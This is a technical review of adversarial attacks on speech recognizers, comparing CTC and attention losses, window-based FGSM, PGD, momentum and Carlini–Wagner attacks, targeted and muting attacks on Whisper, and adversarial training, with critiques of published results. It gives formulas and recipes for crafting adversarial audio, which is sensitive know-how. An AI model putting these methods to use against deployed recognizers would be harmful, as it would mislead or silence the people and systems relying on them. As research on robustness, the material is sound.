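The summed loss relies on teacher forcing, but a decoder in use continues from its own output. *Exploring Hybrid CTC/Attention End-to-End Speech Recognition* (Kürzinger, 2024) describes a recurrent decoder whose input at each step includes its previous internal state and the token it has just predicted. Once the noise has changed a token, the loss terms for later tokens are still computed from the original token, which the decoder no longer receives.

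Suppose the noise lowers the probability of the correct first token from 0.8 to 0.4 and raises a competitor's to 0.5, so the decoder outputs the competitor. Suppose also that the correct second token has a probability of 0.95 after the correct first token but only 0.3 after the wrong one. The teacher-forced loss still uses the 0.95, so it is 0.92 for the first token and 0.05 for the second. The second token therefore appears safe, although the actual transcript probably has two errors.

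The gradient doesn't account for how one wrong token affects later ones. Picking the most probable token is a discrete choice, which an infinitesimal change in the audio doesn't alter. FGSM therefore can't favour the token whose misrecognition would disrupt the rest of the sentence most. The mismatch can also weaken the attack, because the part of the noise meant for later tokens was computed for one prefix and may have little effect once the decoder has produced a different one.

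After a decoder makes its first mistake, the amount of further error varies. *Attentional Speech Recognition Models Misbehave on Out-of-domain Utterances* (2020) reports many five-second recordings, unfamiliar to the model but free of adversarial noise, for which an attention model wrote more than 500 characters. An older type of recognizer, which works frame by frame and was trained on the same data, did not produce such transcripts. A CTC model with self-attention in its encoder also showed the problem, though less, so a decoder continuing from its own mistakes cannot be the whole explanation.

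Adversarial noise does not always cause such loops. When Kürzinger and colleagues attacked a recognizer on a test set of recorded talks, the wrong transcripts were about as long as the correct ones. Most errors were substitutions, and repeated words or missing passages were rare, so the decoder mostly stayed aligned with the recording.

In *GhostPrefix*, Liu, Innuganti and Yan (2026) had a related difficulty with a different kind of attack, which plays a sound of about one second before the speech and is meant to work on any recording. They first tried to raise the cross-entropy on the recognizer's own clean transcript. They call this reference a "moving target" because it differs between recordings and the decoder shifts further as the sound changes. On encoder-decoder models, sounds trained this way transferred poorly to new recordings. They switched to a loss that pushes the encoder's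 output as far as possible from its clean values. This loss involves no tokens, so it has no fixed prefix and no competition between token gradients. FGSM on a single recording has a fixed reference, but the decoder still shifts as the audio changes.

### Static and moving windows

Kürzinger and colleagues tried to turn the knock-on effect to the attacker's advantage. If one wrong token can throw off the decoding that follows, an attacker may not need to attack every token. They also suspected that a sum over the whole sentence would dissipate noise that works on one part of it. Their static window therefore adds up only the losses of l_w consecutive tokens, starting with token γ:

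δ_SW = ε·sign(∇_x Σ_{u=γ}^{γ+l_w−1} ℓ_u)

FGSM adds noise of size ε to the whole recording, however few tokens are in the loss. Restricting the loss to a window of tokens changes only the signs of the noise, which are then chosen for their effect on those tokens, so the gradients of other tokens can't outweigh theirs.

The researchers found that the effect of a static window depended strongly on its position in the sentence, and that some windows changed only a few words. Their moving window repeats the window at intervals of ν tokens. If G_i is the gradient of the summed losses in window i, the noise is

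δ_MW = ε·sign(Σ_i G_i / ‖G_i‖₁), where window i covers tokens iν + 1 to iν + l_w

This applies the normalization from the worked example to windows of tokens; in the example, each window holds one token. The normalization comes from an iterative attack that accumulates gradients over many steps. It prevents one window with a large gradient from determining all the signs, but token gradients within a window can still outweigh or cancel each other, as in the plain sum, and normalized windows can still cancel each other. A stride longer than the window skips some tokens, while a shorter one makes the windows overlap, so most tokens count more than once.

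The summation limits in these two formulas correct those printed in the 2020 paper. The paper sums the static window from γ to l_w, but one of its examples has γ = 4 and l_w = 3, which would make the sum empty and the noise zero. The moving window has a similar error. With a stride of 4 and a length of 2, only the first window would contain any tokens, and the formula would divide zero by zero for the others. Kürzinger later changed the upper limits to γ + l_w and iν + l_w, but these include one token too many, since he describes a window of length four as covering four tokens. The attacks did change the transcripts, so the program evidently computed something other than the sums printed in 2020.

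Kürzinger also argues that skipping parts of the sentence saves computation, but the moving window should take more computation than the plain sum. The plain sum needs one backward pass, while normalizing requires each window's gradient separately, and so a separate backward pass through the encoder for each window. A sentence of 46 tokens with a stride of 4 takes twelve passes.

### A case study with two synthetic sentences

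Kürzinger and colleagues compared noise from the CTC loss with noise from the two kinds of window on a hybrid recognizer, with ε = 0.3 on the log-mel features. They used two synthesized sentences to avoid interference from background noise. "Anie" is the sentence "Anie gave Christina a present and it was beautiful", and "Peter" is the Peter Piper tongue twister, including the question that follows it. They computed the noise against the recognizer's own transcript, which already had small mistakes such as "any" for "Anie".

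CTC noise gave a CER of 41.3% on "Peter" and 36.4% on "Anie". For the attention loss, the paper reports 54.3% on "Peter" with a moving window and 50.0% on "Anie" with a static window. Mixing CTC noise into the attention noise lowered both attention rates.

The figures are probably not character error rates. All four correspond to whole numbers of errors out of 22 for "Anie" (8 and 11) and out of 46 for "Peter" (19 and 25), but the sentences have far more letters than that. The recognizer outputs subword tokens from a set of 500, and the sentences are likely to contain about 22 and 46 of them. The printed transcript of the static-window attack differs from the true sentence by 22% when counted in characters, and that of the moving-window attack by 29%.

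Kürzinger also prints the transcripts for the CTC noise and for further window settings, so readers can count the word errors in all of them against the true sentences.

| Sentence | Noise | Published CER | Word errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Anie", 9 words | None | – | 1 |
| "Anie" | CTC loss | 36.4% | 6 |
| "Anie" | Static window, 3 tokens from the 4th | 50.0% | 5 |
| "Anie" | Moving window, length 2, stride 3 | – | 7 |
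| "Peter", 16 words | None | – | 3 |
| "Peter" | CTC loss | 41.3% | 8 |
| "Peter" | Static window, 4 tokens from the 26th | – | 13 |
| "Peter" | Moving window, length 2, stride 4 | 54.3% | 9 |
| "Peter" | Moving window, length 3, stride 3 | – | 14 |

Kürzinger reports word error rates of 87.5% for the static window on "Peter" and 93.8% for the stronger moving window. Each rate corresponds to one more word error than the transcripts contain.

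On "Anie", static-window noise does more damage than CTC noise by the published error rates, but CTC noise causes more word errors. The two are tied in characters, with each transcript 11 edits out of 50 from the truth. On "Peter", every attention-based setting does more damage than CTC noise, but the choice of window matters more than the choice of loss. The stronger moving window causes five more word errors than the weaker one, which causes only one more than CTC noise. A four-token static window also does more damage than the weaker moving window, although Kürzinger and colleagues report that moving windows generally gave higher error rates than static ones.

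The transcripts also give some evidence of how the damage spreads. With the static window on "Anie", the recognizer wrote "any game christian out priasant" and then got "and it was beautiful" right. The noise was just as loud over those last four words, but it had not been computed for them, and the decoder recovered from its earlier errors. On "Peter", the window begins at token 26, past the middle of the sentence, yet the recognizer wrote the first word as "either". A decoder's mistakes can only affect later tokens, so noise computed for the later tokens must have disturbed the first word directly, through the audio. Beam search may be an exception, because it compares whole candidate sentences and can revise an early word based on later ones.

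Two sentences are enough to show that the method can work, since noise computed from four tokens corrupted most of a sixteen-word transcript, but too few to rank the losses. One word error changes WER by 11 percentage points on "Anie" and 6 on "Peter". The researchers note that the best window length and stride vary by sentence. CTC noise has no such settings, so the comparison includes several attention-loss attempts for each CTC attempt. Choosing the windows on one set of sentences and testing them on another would have removed the advantage of the extra attempts. A tongue twister full of near-identical words is also easy to disrupt.

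The case study lacks a more basic comparison with the plain sum over all tokens, which the windows were meant to improve on. The closest result is the strongest attack on "Peter". With its stated length and stride of 3, it includes every token once and differs from the plain sum only by normalizing each group of three tokens. This setting did better than the one that skips half the tokens, so the case study gives little support to the idea that a few well-chosen tokens work better than all of them.

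### Extra weight on the first token

A window gives some tokens a weight of one and the rest a weight of zero. Weights can also vary less abruptly, as in a targeted attack on Whisper, OpenAI's attention-based recognizer. Olivier and Raj (2022), in *There is more than one kind of robustness*, had trouble making Whisper write a chosen sentence with the ordinary Carlini–Wagner attack, an iterative method that trades closeness to the target against loudness. They observed that the first token was particularly hard to push towards the target, and changed the loss to

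L = [(1 + λ)·ℓ₁ + Σ_{u=2}^{U} ℓ_u] / (U + λ)

Here U is the number of tokens in the target sentence and each ℓ_u is the cross-entropy of one target token. The paper sets λ to 1, so the first token counts twice. In a ten-token target, this raises its share of the total weight from 10% to 18%. The paper uses this weighting only for the targeted attack and keeps the ordinary cross-entropy for the untargeted one. It gives no success rates for the targeted attack without the extra weight, so it is unclear how much the change contributed.

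Teacher forcing is a likely reason the first token is so hard to change. The target was "OK Google, browse to evil.com". When the attack computes the loss for "Google", the decoder already has "OK" in its prefix, and what it has learned about language makes "Google" more plausible. The first token has no words before it, so the change must come entirely from the noise. It also matters more than the others, because all the later losses are computed with a prefix that begins with it. If the decoder starts with the wrong word, those losses can be low without the target ever appearing. In an untargeted attack, any wrong token counts as a success, so the attack doesn't particularly need to begin with the first.

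In 2026, Liu and colleagues still gave Whisper's first token a larger weight in the version of their attack that replaces the whole transcript. They attribute the influence of early tokens to the decoder's structure, in which sound at the start of the input mostly affects the first few tokens and every later token depends on those.

An attacker does not always need the later tokens. In *Muting Whisper*, Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024) trained a 0.64-second clip that, when placed before any speech, makes Whisper output its end-of-transcript token first, so decoding stops and the transcript is empty. A CTC recognizer has no such token, so an attacker has to silence it frame by frame.

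*Whisper Smarter, not Harder* (Wong and Shen, 2025) compared a clip trained to maximize the log-probability of the end token at the first position with one trained to maximize its average over the first few positions, using the correct words as the prefix. On the smallest English-only Whisper model, averaging raised the proportion of empty transcripts from 80% to 98%. On a larger model, it lowered the proportion from 95% to 22.5%, but the training had not converged. Most of the paper's results come from single runs, and a second comparison contradicts itself because it lists 99.5% empty transcripts for the larger model alongside an average transcript length no shorter than that of unattacked speech.

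## Combining both losses, and training on the resulting noise

An attacker of a hybrid CTC/attention model can use both losses together. Kürzinger and colleagues tried this on the two sentences of their case study. They then trained new recognizers on adversarial noise to see whether those would resist it better.

### Averaging two noises or mixing two losses

Kürzinger and colleagues run FGSM twice on the same recording, once with the windowed attention loss and once with the CTC loss. They add a weighted average of the two noises to the features:

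x' = x + (1 − ξ)·δ_att + ξ·δ_CTC, with ξ between 0 and 1

Each entry of δ_att and δ_CTC is either +ε or −ε. Where the two have the same sign, their weighted average has size ε for any weight ξ. Where the signs differ, its size is |1 − 2ξ|·ε. In the case study, ξ is 0.5, so opposite signs cancel and every entry of the mixed noise is +ε, 0 or −ε.

The cancelled entries carry no energy. If the signs differ in a fraction d of the n entries, then

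‖δ‖₂² = n·ε²·[1 − 4ξ(1 − ξ)·d]

At ξ = 0.5, the energy of the noise is n·ε²·(1 − d), so it halves, a drop of 3 dB, when the signs disagree on half the entries. Two unrelated sign patterns would disagree on about half. The gradients of the two losses may agree more often, since they pass through the same encoder and both losses rise when the transcript becomes less likely. The drop would then be smaller than 3 dB.

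An attacker can also mix the losses first and take the sign once:

x' = x + ε·sign(∇_x [λ·L_CTC + (1 − λ)·L_att])

*Hear No Evil* (Das and Chau, 2022) uses a mixed loss of this kind in a targeted PGD attack, with the same weights that the recognizer gives the two outputs when it transcribes. With a single FGSM step, every entry of the noise keeps the full size ε. Where the gradients of the two losses have opposite signs, the larger weighted gradient determines the sign of the noise. The mixed loss matches the hybrid model more closely than the averaged noise does, because training also adds the losses before computing a gradient, although Kürzinger describes the averaged noise as mirroring the model's structure.

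The difference shows up in an example with four input values and the gradients

g_att = (0.5, −0.1, 0.3, −0.2), g_CTC = (0.2, 0.4, −0.1, −0.6)

The table gives the rise in each loss to first order, with equal weights for the two combined noises.

| Noise | Entries | Attention loss | CTC loss | Mean of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | (+, −, +, −) | +1.1ε | +0.3ε | +0.7ε |
| CTC only | (+, +, −, −) | +0.3ε | +1.3ε | +0.8ε |
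| Average of the two noises | (+, 0, 0, −) | +0.7ε | +0.8ε | +0.75ε |
| Sign of the mixed loss | (+, +, +, −) | +0.9ε | +1.1ε | +1.0ε |

The third row is exactly the mean of the first two. This holds for any gradients, because the first-order rise in a loss is linear in the noise. As long as the linear approximation is good, averaging two noises can't raise any loss by more than the better of the two does alone, but noise computed from the combined loss isn't subject to this limit.

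The averaged noise has a reasonable direction but is too small. Scaling it up by √2 to restore the lost energy would raise the mean of the two losses by 1.06ε, more than the noise in any other row. Its entries would then exceed the limit of ε, but an attack with an L2 limit could use it.

### The mixed noise in the case study

In the case study, mixing in CTC noise made the attack weaker. On "Anie", the published error rate fell from 50.0% with a static attention window to 31.8% with the averaged noise. On "Peter", it fell from 54.3% with a moving window to 34.8%. Both rates are also below those for CTC noise alone (36.4% and 41.3%). If the rates count subword tokens, as seems likely, the averaged noise caused 7 errors instead of 11 on "Anie" and 16 instead of 25 on "Peter".

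Kürzinger prints transcripts of the averaged noise for four window settings. Counting their word errors against the true sentences gives similar results, with one difference.

| Sentence and window | Attention noise | Averaged noise | CTC noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Anie", static, 3 tokens from the 4th | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| "Anie", moving, length 2, stride 3 | 7 | 4 | 6 |
| "Peter", static, 4 tokens from the 26th | 13 | 8 | 8 |
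| "Peter", moving, length 3, stride 3 | 14 | 9 | 8 |

The averaged noise causes fewer word errors than attention noise at every setting, but it falls below CTC noise only on "Anie".

The lost energy may explain why the attack was weaker. This is an inference, since neither the paper nor Kürzinger's dissertation reports how often the two signs disagreed. The linear argument alone would place the averaged noise between the two noises it combines, as on "Peter" in the word counts, rather than below both. But an error appears only when the noise shifts a token's probability far enough. In the two-frame CTC example, the loss nearly tripled and the transcript stayed the same. A weaker noise can fall just short for several tokens at once. Repeating the attack with the averaged noise scaled back up, or with the sign taken after mixing, would test this explanation.

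### The attack on TED-LIUM 2

The larger experiment uses TED-LIUM 2, which contains more than 200 hours of recorded talks. Its baseline is a pretrained hybrid recognizer from ESPnet, an open-source speech toolkit. Kürzinger and colleagues set ε to 0.3 on the log-mel features and computed the noise from the attention loss alone, using a moving window of four tokens with a stride of two.

A hybrid recognizer can transcribe with the attention decoder alone or with both outputs. In joint decoding, the beam search ranks a candidate transcript y by

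score(y) = w·ln P_CTC(y | x) + (1 − w)·ln P_att(y | x)

Here w is 0.5. A language model can add a third term, which the researchers weighted at 1.0. The table shows the baseline's WER on the normal test set, the adversarial one and two copies with white noise.

| Decoding | Clean | Adversarial | White noise, 30 dB | White noise, 5 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 22.8% | 89.1% | 25.8% | 78.8% |
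| Joint | 18.6% | 89.9% | 21.3% | 68.3% |
| Joint with language model | 18.3% | 92.2% | 20.8% | 72.7% |

The attack raises the WER from 22.8% to 89.1% with attention-only decoding and from 18.6% to 89.9% with joint decoding. Adding the CTC output lowers the WER by 4 points on clean speech and by 10 points in loud white noise, but the advantage disappears under attack.

The experiment can't show whether the CTC output is weaker than the attention output. The noise came from the attention loss alone, so it affected the CTC output only through the shared encoder. The researchers computed no CTC noise for this test set and never decoded with the CTC output by itself. The two error rates under attack are also too close to be strong evidence, and their order reverses when measured by CER, which is 90.7% for attention-only decoding and 86.1% for joint decoding.

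Comparing the baseline with the recognizers the researchers trained is also inconclusive, because the baseline has 50 million parameters and the new models have 14 million. The baseline's encoder also reads the recording in only one direction, while theirs reads it in both.

The white noise columns may exaggerate how much more harmful adversarial noise is than ordinary noise. White noise leaves the WER between 68% and 79% even at 5 dB, but adversarial noise with ε = 0.3 may be louder than that. On VoxForge, a collection of short sentences read by volunteers, Kürzinger converted such noise to audio and estimated an SNR below 0 dB for most recordings. The estimate is rough because it takes the power of the noise to be the difference in power between the altered and unaltered audio, which is correct only if noise and speech are uncorrelated. Still, a fair comparison would have needed white noise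 as loud as the adversarial noise.

### Training on adversarial noise

The same noise can serve as training data. In adversarial training, a recognizer learns from altered recordings together with their correct transcripts. In 2018, Sun and colleagues applied it to an older kind of recognizer, in which a convolutional network assigns each frame to one of about 2,000 classes of speech sound. They repeated these steps for each small batch of training examples:

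1. Update the weights on the original batch, as in ordinary training.
2. Compute the FGSM noise for every example, using the updated weights and the correct labels.
3. Add the noise to the features and keep the labels unchanged.
4. Update the weights a second time, on the altered batch.

The noise depends on the current weights, so it changes throughout training and continues to exploit the network's current weaknesses. Each batch requires roughly three forward and backward passes instead of one.

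Sun and colleagues wanted a recognizer that copes with ordinary noise, and they tested theirs on it. On Aurora-4, a set of read newspaper sentences with added noise and different microphones, the average WER fell from 11.05% to 9.49%. Nearly all of the gain came from the hardest recordings, those with both noise and an unfamiliar microphone, where the WER fell from 18.11% to 14.75%. The WER on clean speech rose slightly, from 3.21% to 3.51%. On CHiME-4's real recordings from buses, cafés and streets, the WER fell from 30.55% to 28.82%. Label leaking cannot have improved these results, because the test recordings contained no FGSM noise.

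They also tested whether the gradient mattered or whether any extra noise would have worked as well. They started with a recognizer that had been trained to imitate a second network's outputs on clean speech and had a WER of 9.70% on Aurora-4. Training with FGSM noise lowered the WER to 8.50%, while noise of the same size with random signs lowered it only to 9.48%.

A year later, Sun and colleagues applied the method to attention models for Mandarin. They tested FGSM noise alongside a second technique, local distributional smoothness, which penalizes a recognizer if a small disturbance changes its output probabilities. On AISHELL-1, a public collection of read Mandarin, they reduced the CER by a relative 18.4% on noisy speech and 16.7% on clean speech. On the much larger AISHELL-2, the reduction was 7.0% to 12.2%. They note that the benefit shrinks as the training set grows and covers more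 conditions.

Kürzinger and colleagues adopted this scheme for their hybrid and were the first of these groups to test the result on adversarial noise. They trained each model for ten epochs, or passes through the data, using ordinary training for the first five. In the last five, each batch had a 5% chance of gaining an adversarial copy, and training then minimized the sum of the losses on the original and the copy. They drew ε at random between 0 and 0.3 for each copy so that the model would not adapt to a single noise level. They trained one model on attention noise (ξ = 0) and another on the averaged noise (ξ = 0.5).

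This method uses far fewer adversarial batches than Sun and colleagues' 2018 recipe, which altered every batch. A 5% chance of an adversarial batch in half of the epochs gives about one for every forty original batches, with an average ε of 0.15. Windowed noise needs many backward passes, which is a practical reason to use little of it.

### How much of the improvement came from the training

The paper reports that under attack, the two adversarially trained models have a WER between 56.8% and 65.0%, depending on the model and the decoding, compared with about 90% for the ESPnet baseline. On clean speech, the best WER falls from 18.3% to 16.5%, a relative improvement of about 10%.

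The baseline differs from the new models in size and encoder direction, so these figures don't isolate the effect of adversarial training. In his dissertation, Kürzinger later added the missing control, a bidirectional model with ordinary training. The table gives the WER without a language model.

| Model | Clean, attention only | Clean, joint | Adversarial, attention only | Adversarial, joint |
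|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPnet baseline | 22.8% | 18.6% | 89.1% | 89.9% |
| Bidirectional, ordinary training | 20.2% | 16.8% | 67.7% | 60.8% |
| Trained on attention noise | 19.6% | 16.9% | 63.3% | 56.8% |
| Trained on averaged noise | 19.8% | 16.5% | 65.0% | 58.6% |

Most of the improvement appears without adversarial training. With joint decoding, the ordinary bidirectional model is already 29 points better than the baseline under attack. Adversarial training on attention noise adds 4 points, for the best total improvement of 33 points, and training on averaged noise adds 2.

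The gain on clean speech shrinks in the same way. The drop in WER from 18.3% to 16.5% is between a baseline that uses a language model and a new model that doesn't. When neither uses a language model, changing the model lowers the WER from 18.6% to 16.8%, and training on averaged noise lowers it to 16.5%. The model trained on attention noise has a WER of 16.9%, no better than the control. Each figure comes from a single trained model, and differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

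The results for white noise are similar. At 5 dB with joint decoding, the control has a WER of 66.1%, and the two adversarially trained models have WERs of 65.0% and 65.8%. Sun and colleagues had found larger benefits against ordinary noise, perhaps because they used far more adversarial examples.

Kürzinger observes that attention noise was the strongest kind in his attacks but was not clearly better as training data. The margins in the table are too small to support a firmer conclusion. The model trained on attention noise does slightly better under attack, but the test noise also came from the attention loss, so the model was tested on the same kind of noise it had trained on.

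### Noise that may have come from another model

Kürzinger and colleagues don't state which model's gradients they used to compute the adversarial test set. They list it as one of four datasets that all the models decoded, which suggests but doesn't prove that they used a single fixed set. Andronic, who worked with the same group, computed new noise for each of the recognizers she tested.

If the noise came from the ESPnet baseline, as the noise for the two sentences did, only the baseline faced a true white-box attack, and the other models faced noise made for a different network. That could explain why a model with no adversarial training was so much more resistant than the baseline. It would also mean that nobody tested the defence against an attacker who knows the defended model. If the researchers instead recomputed the noise for each model, the 29 points reflect real differences between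 the networks.

Either way, the defended models were trained only on noise from a single gradient step. A network can learn to resist that kind of step and still fail when the attacker recomputes the gradient and takes another. *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition* (2021), a paper on a different defence, describes Sun and colleagues' 2018 method as simpler but "not nearly as robust" as training on PGD noise.

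More recent work uses stronger noise, and its results look different for both resistance to attacks and accuracy on clean speech. In the *Beyond Waveform Robustness* experiments, adversarial training considerably weakens a multi-step form of FGSM, but error rates remain high under the attack on learned speech features. Better resistance can also reduce accuracy on clean speech. In *TransferBreaker* (2026), a recognizer fine-tuned with adversarial examples has a clean WER of 18.9%, compared with 16.4% after ordinary fine-tuning.

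## Attacks that take many gradient steps

FGSM uses the signs of the gradient at the clean recording, but the gradient changes as the noise grows, and some of the signs become wrong. A multi-step attack corrects them by recomputing the gradient after each small step. Common attacks differ in how they choose the direction of each step and how they keep the noise small. They require only a differentiable loss, so they work on both CTC and attention models.

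### Projected gradient descent

The simplest extension, iterative FGSM, repeats the sign step with a step size α that is smaller than ε. PGD adds a projection Π, which moves the result back to the nearest point within the noise limit:

x_{t+1} = Π(x_t + α·sign(∇L(x_t)))

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) treats FGSM as the one-step case of this rule. For a maximum-norm limit, the projection clips each noise value to the range from −ε to ε. The attack can start from the clean recording or from random noise within the limit. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks with Better Optimizer* (2020) reserves the name PGD for the version with a random start, but usage varies, so readers can't tell from the name alone where an attack began.

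Taking small steps can keep an attack from overshooting. Suppose the loss rises as one audio sample moves up by 0.3ε and falls beyond that point. FGSM moves the sample by the full ε and overshoots. PGD with α = ε/40 reaches the peak after 12 steps and then moves back and forth around it. In *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) found that FGSM fooled an image classifier on 72.3% of images, while ten steps of iterative FGSM with the same ε fooled it on all of them. FGSM even became less successful when they allowed very large noise.

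With an L2 limit, the step follows the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length:

x_{t+1} = Π(x_t + α·∇L(x_t) / ‖∇L(x_t)‖₂)

If the L2 norm of the noise now exceeds ε, the projection multiplies all of the noise by ε/‖δ‖₂. Because only the total energy is limited, an attack could concentrate the energy of one second of flat noise into a tenth of a second, at about three times the amplitude.

Olivier and Raj derive the L2 limit from a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), and *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition* derives the maximum-norm limit the same way, so that quiet recordings get quieter noise.

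### Momentum and variance tuning

Dong and colleagues changed the direction of the step. Their momentum attack keeps a running total of past gradients and takes the sign of that total:

g_{t+1} = μ·g_t + ∇L(x_t) / ‖∇L(x_t)‖₁

x_{t+1} = x_t + α·sign(g_{t+1})

The decay factor μ sets how much weight earlier gradients get. At μ = 0 the rule is iterative FGSM, and at μ = 1 it adds up all the gradients so far with equal weight. Dividing a gradient by its L1 norm doesn't change its sign, but it stops a few large gradients from dominating the total. Kürzinger and colleagues adopt this normalization in their moving window, where they apply it across parts of a sentence.

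Momentum helps when gradients alternate in sign. Suppose the normalized gradients for two input values switch between (0.6, 0.4) and (−0.4, 0.6). Iterative FGSM raises the first value and lowers it again at the next step, so it makes no progress on that value. With momentum (μ = 1), the running totals are (0.6, 0.4), (0.2, 1.0), (0.8, 1.4) and so on, so the attack raises both values at every step.

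Wang and He (2021), in *Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks through Variance Tuning*, also use gradients from the surroundings of the current point. At each step their attack draws N random neighbours of x_t and computes

V(x_t) = (average gradient over the neighbours) − ∇L(x_t)

Despite its name, this "gradient variance" is a difference between gradients and not a variance in the statistical sense. The next step adds it to the new gradient before normalizing:

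g_{t+1} = μ·g_t + (∇L(x_t) + V(x_{t−1})) / ‖∇L(x_t) + V(x_{t−1})‖₁

If V came from the current point, the sum would be the average gradient over the neighbours, so the correction smooths out bumps in the loss that exist only at one point. Wang and He use 20 neighbours, drawn from a range 1.5 times as wide as the noise limit, so each step needs 21 gradients instead of one. If that range is zero, the rule is the same as the momentum attack.

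Both methods were designed mainly to make noise transfer to other models. Iterative FGSM already succeeded nearly every time on the image classifiers it attacked directly, so momentum could improve little there. Attacks on speech recognizers have more room for improvement. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* reports that, in 50-step attacks on the small version of Whisper, PGD raised the WER on read English to 61.1%, momentum to 77.7% and variance tuning to 78.8%. PGD and momentum both used an ε of 0.02 and the same step size.

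Some of momentum's advantage may come from louder noise. Dong and colleagues point out that steadier step directions give the noise a larger L2 norm, because fewer steps cancel out. Two attacks with the same maximum-norm limit can therefore differ in SNR. In the Whisper experiment, two of three automatic ratings of speech quality were clearly lower for momentum than for PGD, and the third was about the same.

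### The Carlini–Wagner attack

The attacks above fix the size of the noise and raise the loss as far as they can. The Carlini–Wagner attack instead looks for the quietest noise that produces a chosen sentence. Carlini and Wagner solve

minimize ‖δ‖₂² + c·L(x + δ, y_target), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ τ

The constant c sets how much reaching the target matters relative to keeping the noise quiet. They express the bound τ in decibels relative to the loudest speech sample, which amounts to a maximum-norm limit for each recording. The bound shrinks as the attack proceeds:

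1. Start with a large τ and minimize the objective with Adam, an optimizer that combines momentum with a separate step size for every input value.
2. When the recognizer outputs the target, save the noise, lower τ and continue.
3. Stop when the attack finds no further solution or runs out of steps, and keep the quietest noise that worked.

Carlini and Wagner allowed 5,000 steps, which took about an hour per recording on one graphics processor, and used 20,000 when they started from music instead of speech. Their learning rate of 10 applies to 16-bit samples, whose values run up to about 32,768. Adam moves a value by roughly the learning rate at each step, so 5,000 steps could move a sample by 50,000, more than the largest value it can have. The attack can therefore change samples far enough, and the difficulty is finding which direction to change them.

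A second stage makes the noise quieter. It takes the frame-by-frame labelling π that the first stage reached and holds it fixed. For each frame it then uses the loss

ℓ = max(max_{k≠π_t} f_t(k) − f_t(π_t), 0)

where f_t(k) is the network's score for label k in frame t. This loss is zero as soon as the wanted label leads, so the attack stops working on letters that are already right. (The printed formula has the two scores the other way round, which contradicts the explanation beside it.) Each frame also gets its own constant c_t, because some letters are harder to produce than others. The average noise level fell from −31 to −38 dB, but the result is guaranteed to work only with greedy decoding.

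### Only the loss term changes

In all these attacks, only the loss L depends on the architecture. It is L_CTC for a CTC model, the summed token loss L_att for an attention model, and can be a weighted mixture of the two for a hybrid. The attack computes the gradient of L and passes it to the same update rule in each case. Targeted versions reverse the sign of the step, as with FGSM.

Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026), in *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, attacked Whisper and wav2vec 2.0 using PGD with the same step size, number of steps, starting noise and projection. They used the teacher-forced token loss for Whisper and the CTC loss for wav2vec 2.0, a pretrained encoder with a CTC output.

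The same update rule can differ in effectiveness between CTC and attention models because taking more steps helps the two attacks in different ways. For CTC, each step recomputes the alignment posterior γ, so a targeted attack can move a letter to another frame where it has become easier to place. For an attention model, each step still computes the gradient using the reference prefix, so more steps do not remove the mismatch between teacher forcing and normal decoding.

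Both losses also keep growing as a token the recognizer already gets wrong becomes less likely. Suppose PGD has lowered one correct token's probability to 0.05 while another is still at 0.99. The slopes at their logits are −0.95 and −0.01, so the first token has 95 times as much influence before the gradient reaches the encoder. The next steps may make that token even less likely without changing the transcript further. CTC has the same problem because −ln P also grows without limit as a single letter's probability approaches zero.

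### Step size, step count and the noise limit

A maximum-norm attack with T steps of size α can change an input value by at most T·α. If T·α is smaller than the noise limit ε, the attack cannot use all the noise it is allowed. The table compares T·α with ε for the image attacks of Dong and colleagues and of Wang and He, for PGD and momentum in *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, and for the PGD attack of Prescott and colleagues.

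| Attack | Steps T | Step size α | Reach T·α | Steps from 0 to ε | Steps from −ε to ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum and variance tuning, images | 10 | ε/10 | ε | 10 | 20 |
| PGD and momentum, Whisper-small | 50 | ε/25 | 2ε | 25 | 50 |
| PGD, Whisper and wav2vec 2.0 | 100 | ε/40 | 2.5ε | 40 | 80 |

If an attack's reach (its step size times its number of steps) is exactly ε, the noise never exceeds the limit and needs no projection, but any step in the wrong direction leaves a value short of the limit. For example, if the gradient's sign for one value is positive in seven steps and negative in three, the value ends at 0.4ε. With a reach of 2.5ε over 100 steps, a value that starts at −ε can move all the way to ε and still have 20 steps left for corrections.

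If researchers raise ε but leave α and T unchanged, the attack may be unable to use all the noise it is allowed. Twenty steps of 0.00005 can change a sample by at most 0.001, so an attack that starts from the clean recording can use at most a tenth of a limit of 0.01. Its noise is then at least 20 dB quieter than the limit suggests. The error rate stops rising as ε grows, and the recognizer appears to withstand louder noise than the attack added. Dong and colleagues avoided this when they tested different noise sizes by increasing the number of steps with ε. In the two speech papers in the table, α depends on ε instead.

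An attack needs enough reach, but even then the loss may still be rising when the attack stops. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD on image classifiers until the loss stopped rising, and repeated this from 100,000 random starting points for each of several images. The final losses were close together, which suggests that PGD had found nearly the worst noise available to a gradient-based attack. Their images had only 784 or 3,072 input values, while ten seconds of audio at 16 kHz have 160,000 samples, so the result doesn't establish whether starting points matter as little for speech recognizers.

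### What an attack that stops early measures

The WER under attack is a lower bound on the damage possible within the noise limit, because the attack found noise that does that much damage but may have missed worse noise in the steps it had. A failed attack therefore doesn't prove that no harmful noise exists. For the Carlini–Wagner attack, the loudness of the noise it finds is an upper bound on the minimum needed, since a longer run might find quieter noise that also works.

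This matters for comparing architectures because the bound can be tight for one model and loose for the other. Suppose an attack raises model A's WER by 2 points per step until it levels off at 60%, and model B's by 0.4 points per step until it levels off at 90%. After 50 steps, A is at 60% and B is at 20%, so B looks much more robust. After 225 steps, B is at 90% and A is still at 60%. The 50-step test correctly showed that B is harder to optimize against, but it didn't show that there is little harmful noise near B's inputs.

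Fifty steps of PGD gave only a loose lower bound on the possible damage to Whisper-small, understating it by at least 16 points. The momentum attack had the same maximum-norm limit, so the noise it found was also allowed under PGD. A comparison with a CTC model based only on the PGD figure would also understate the damage to Whisper-small.

Olivier and Raj attacked every model with 100 steps of PGD or 5,000 steps of Carlini–Wagner, and justified these numbers on the grounds that they were at least as large as those in the original attack papers. Using the same number of steps for every model makes a study easy to repeat, but a number that was enough for the models in the original papers may be too small for a deeper model.

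### Gradient masking and its warning signs

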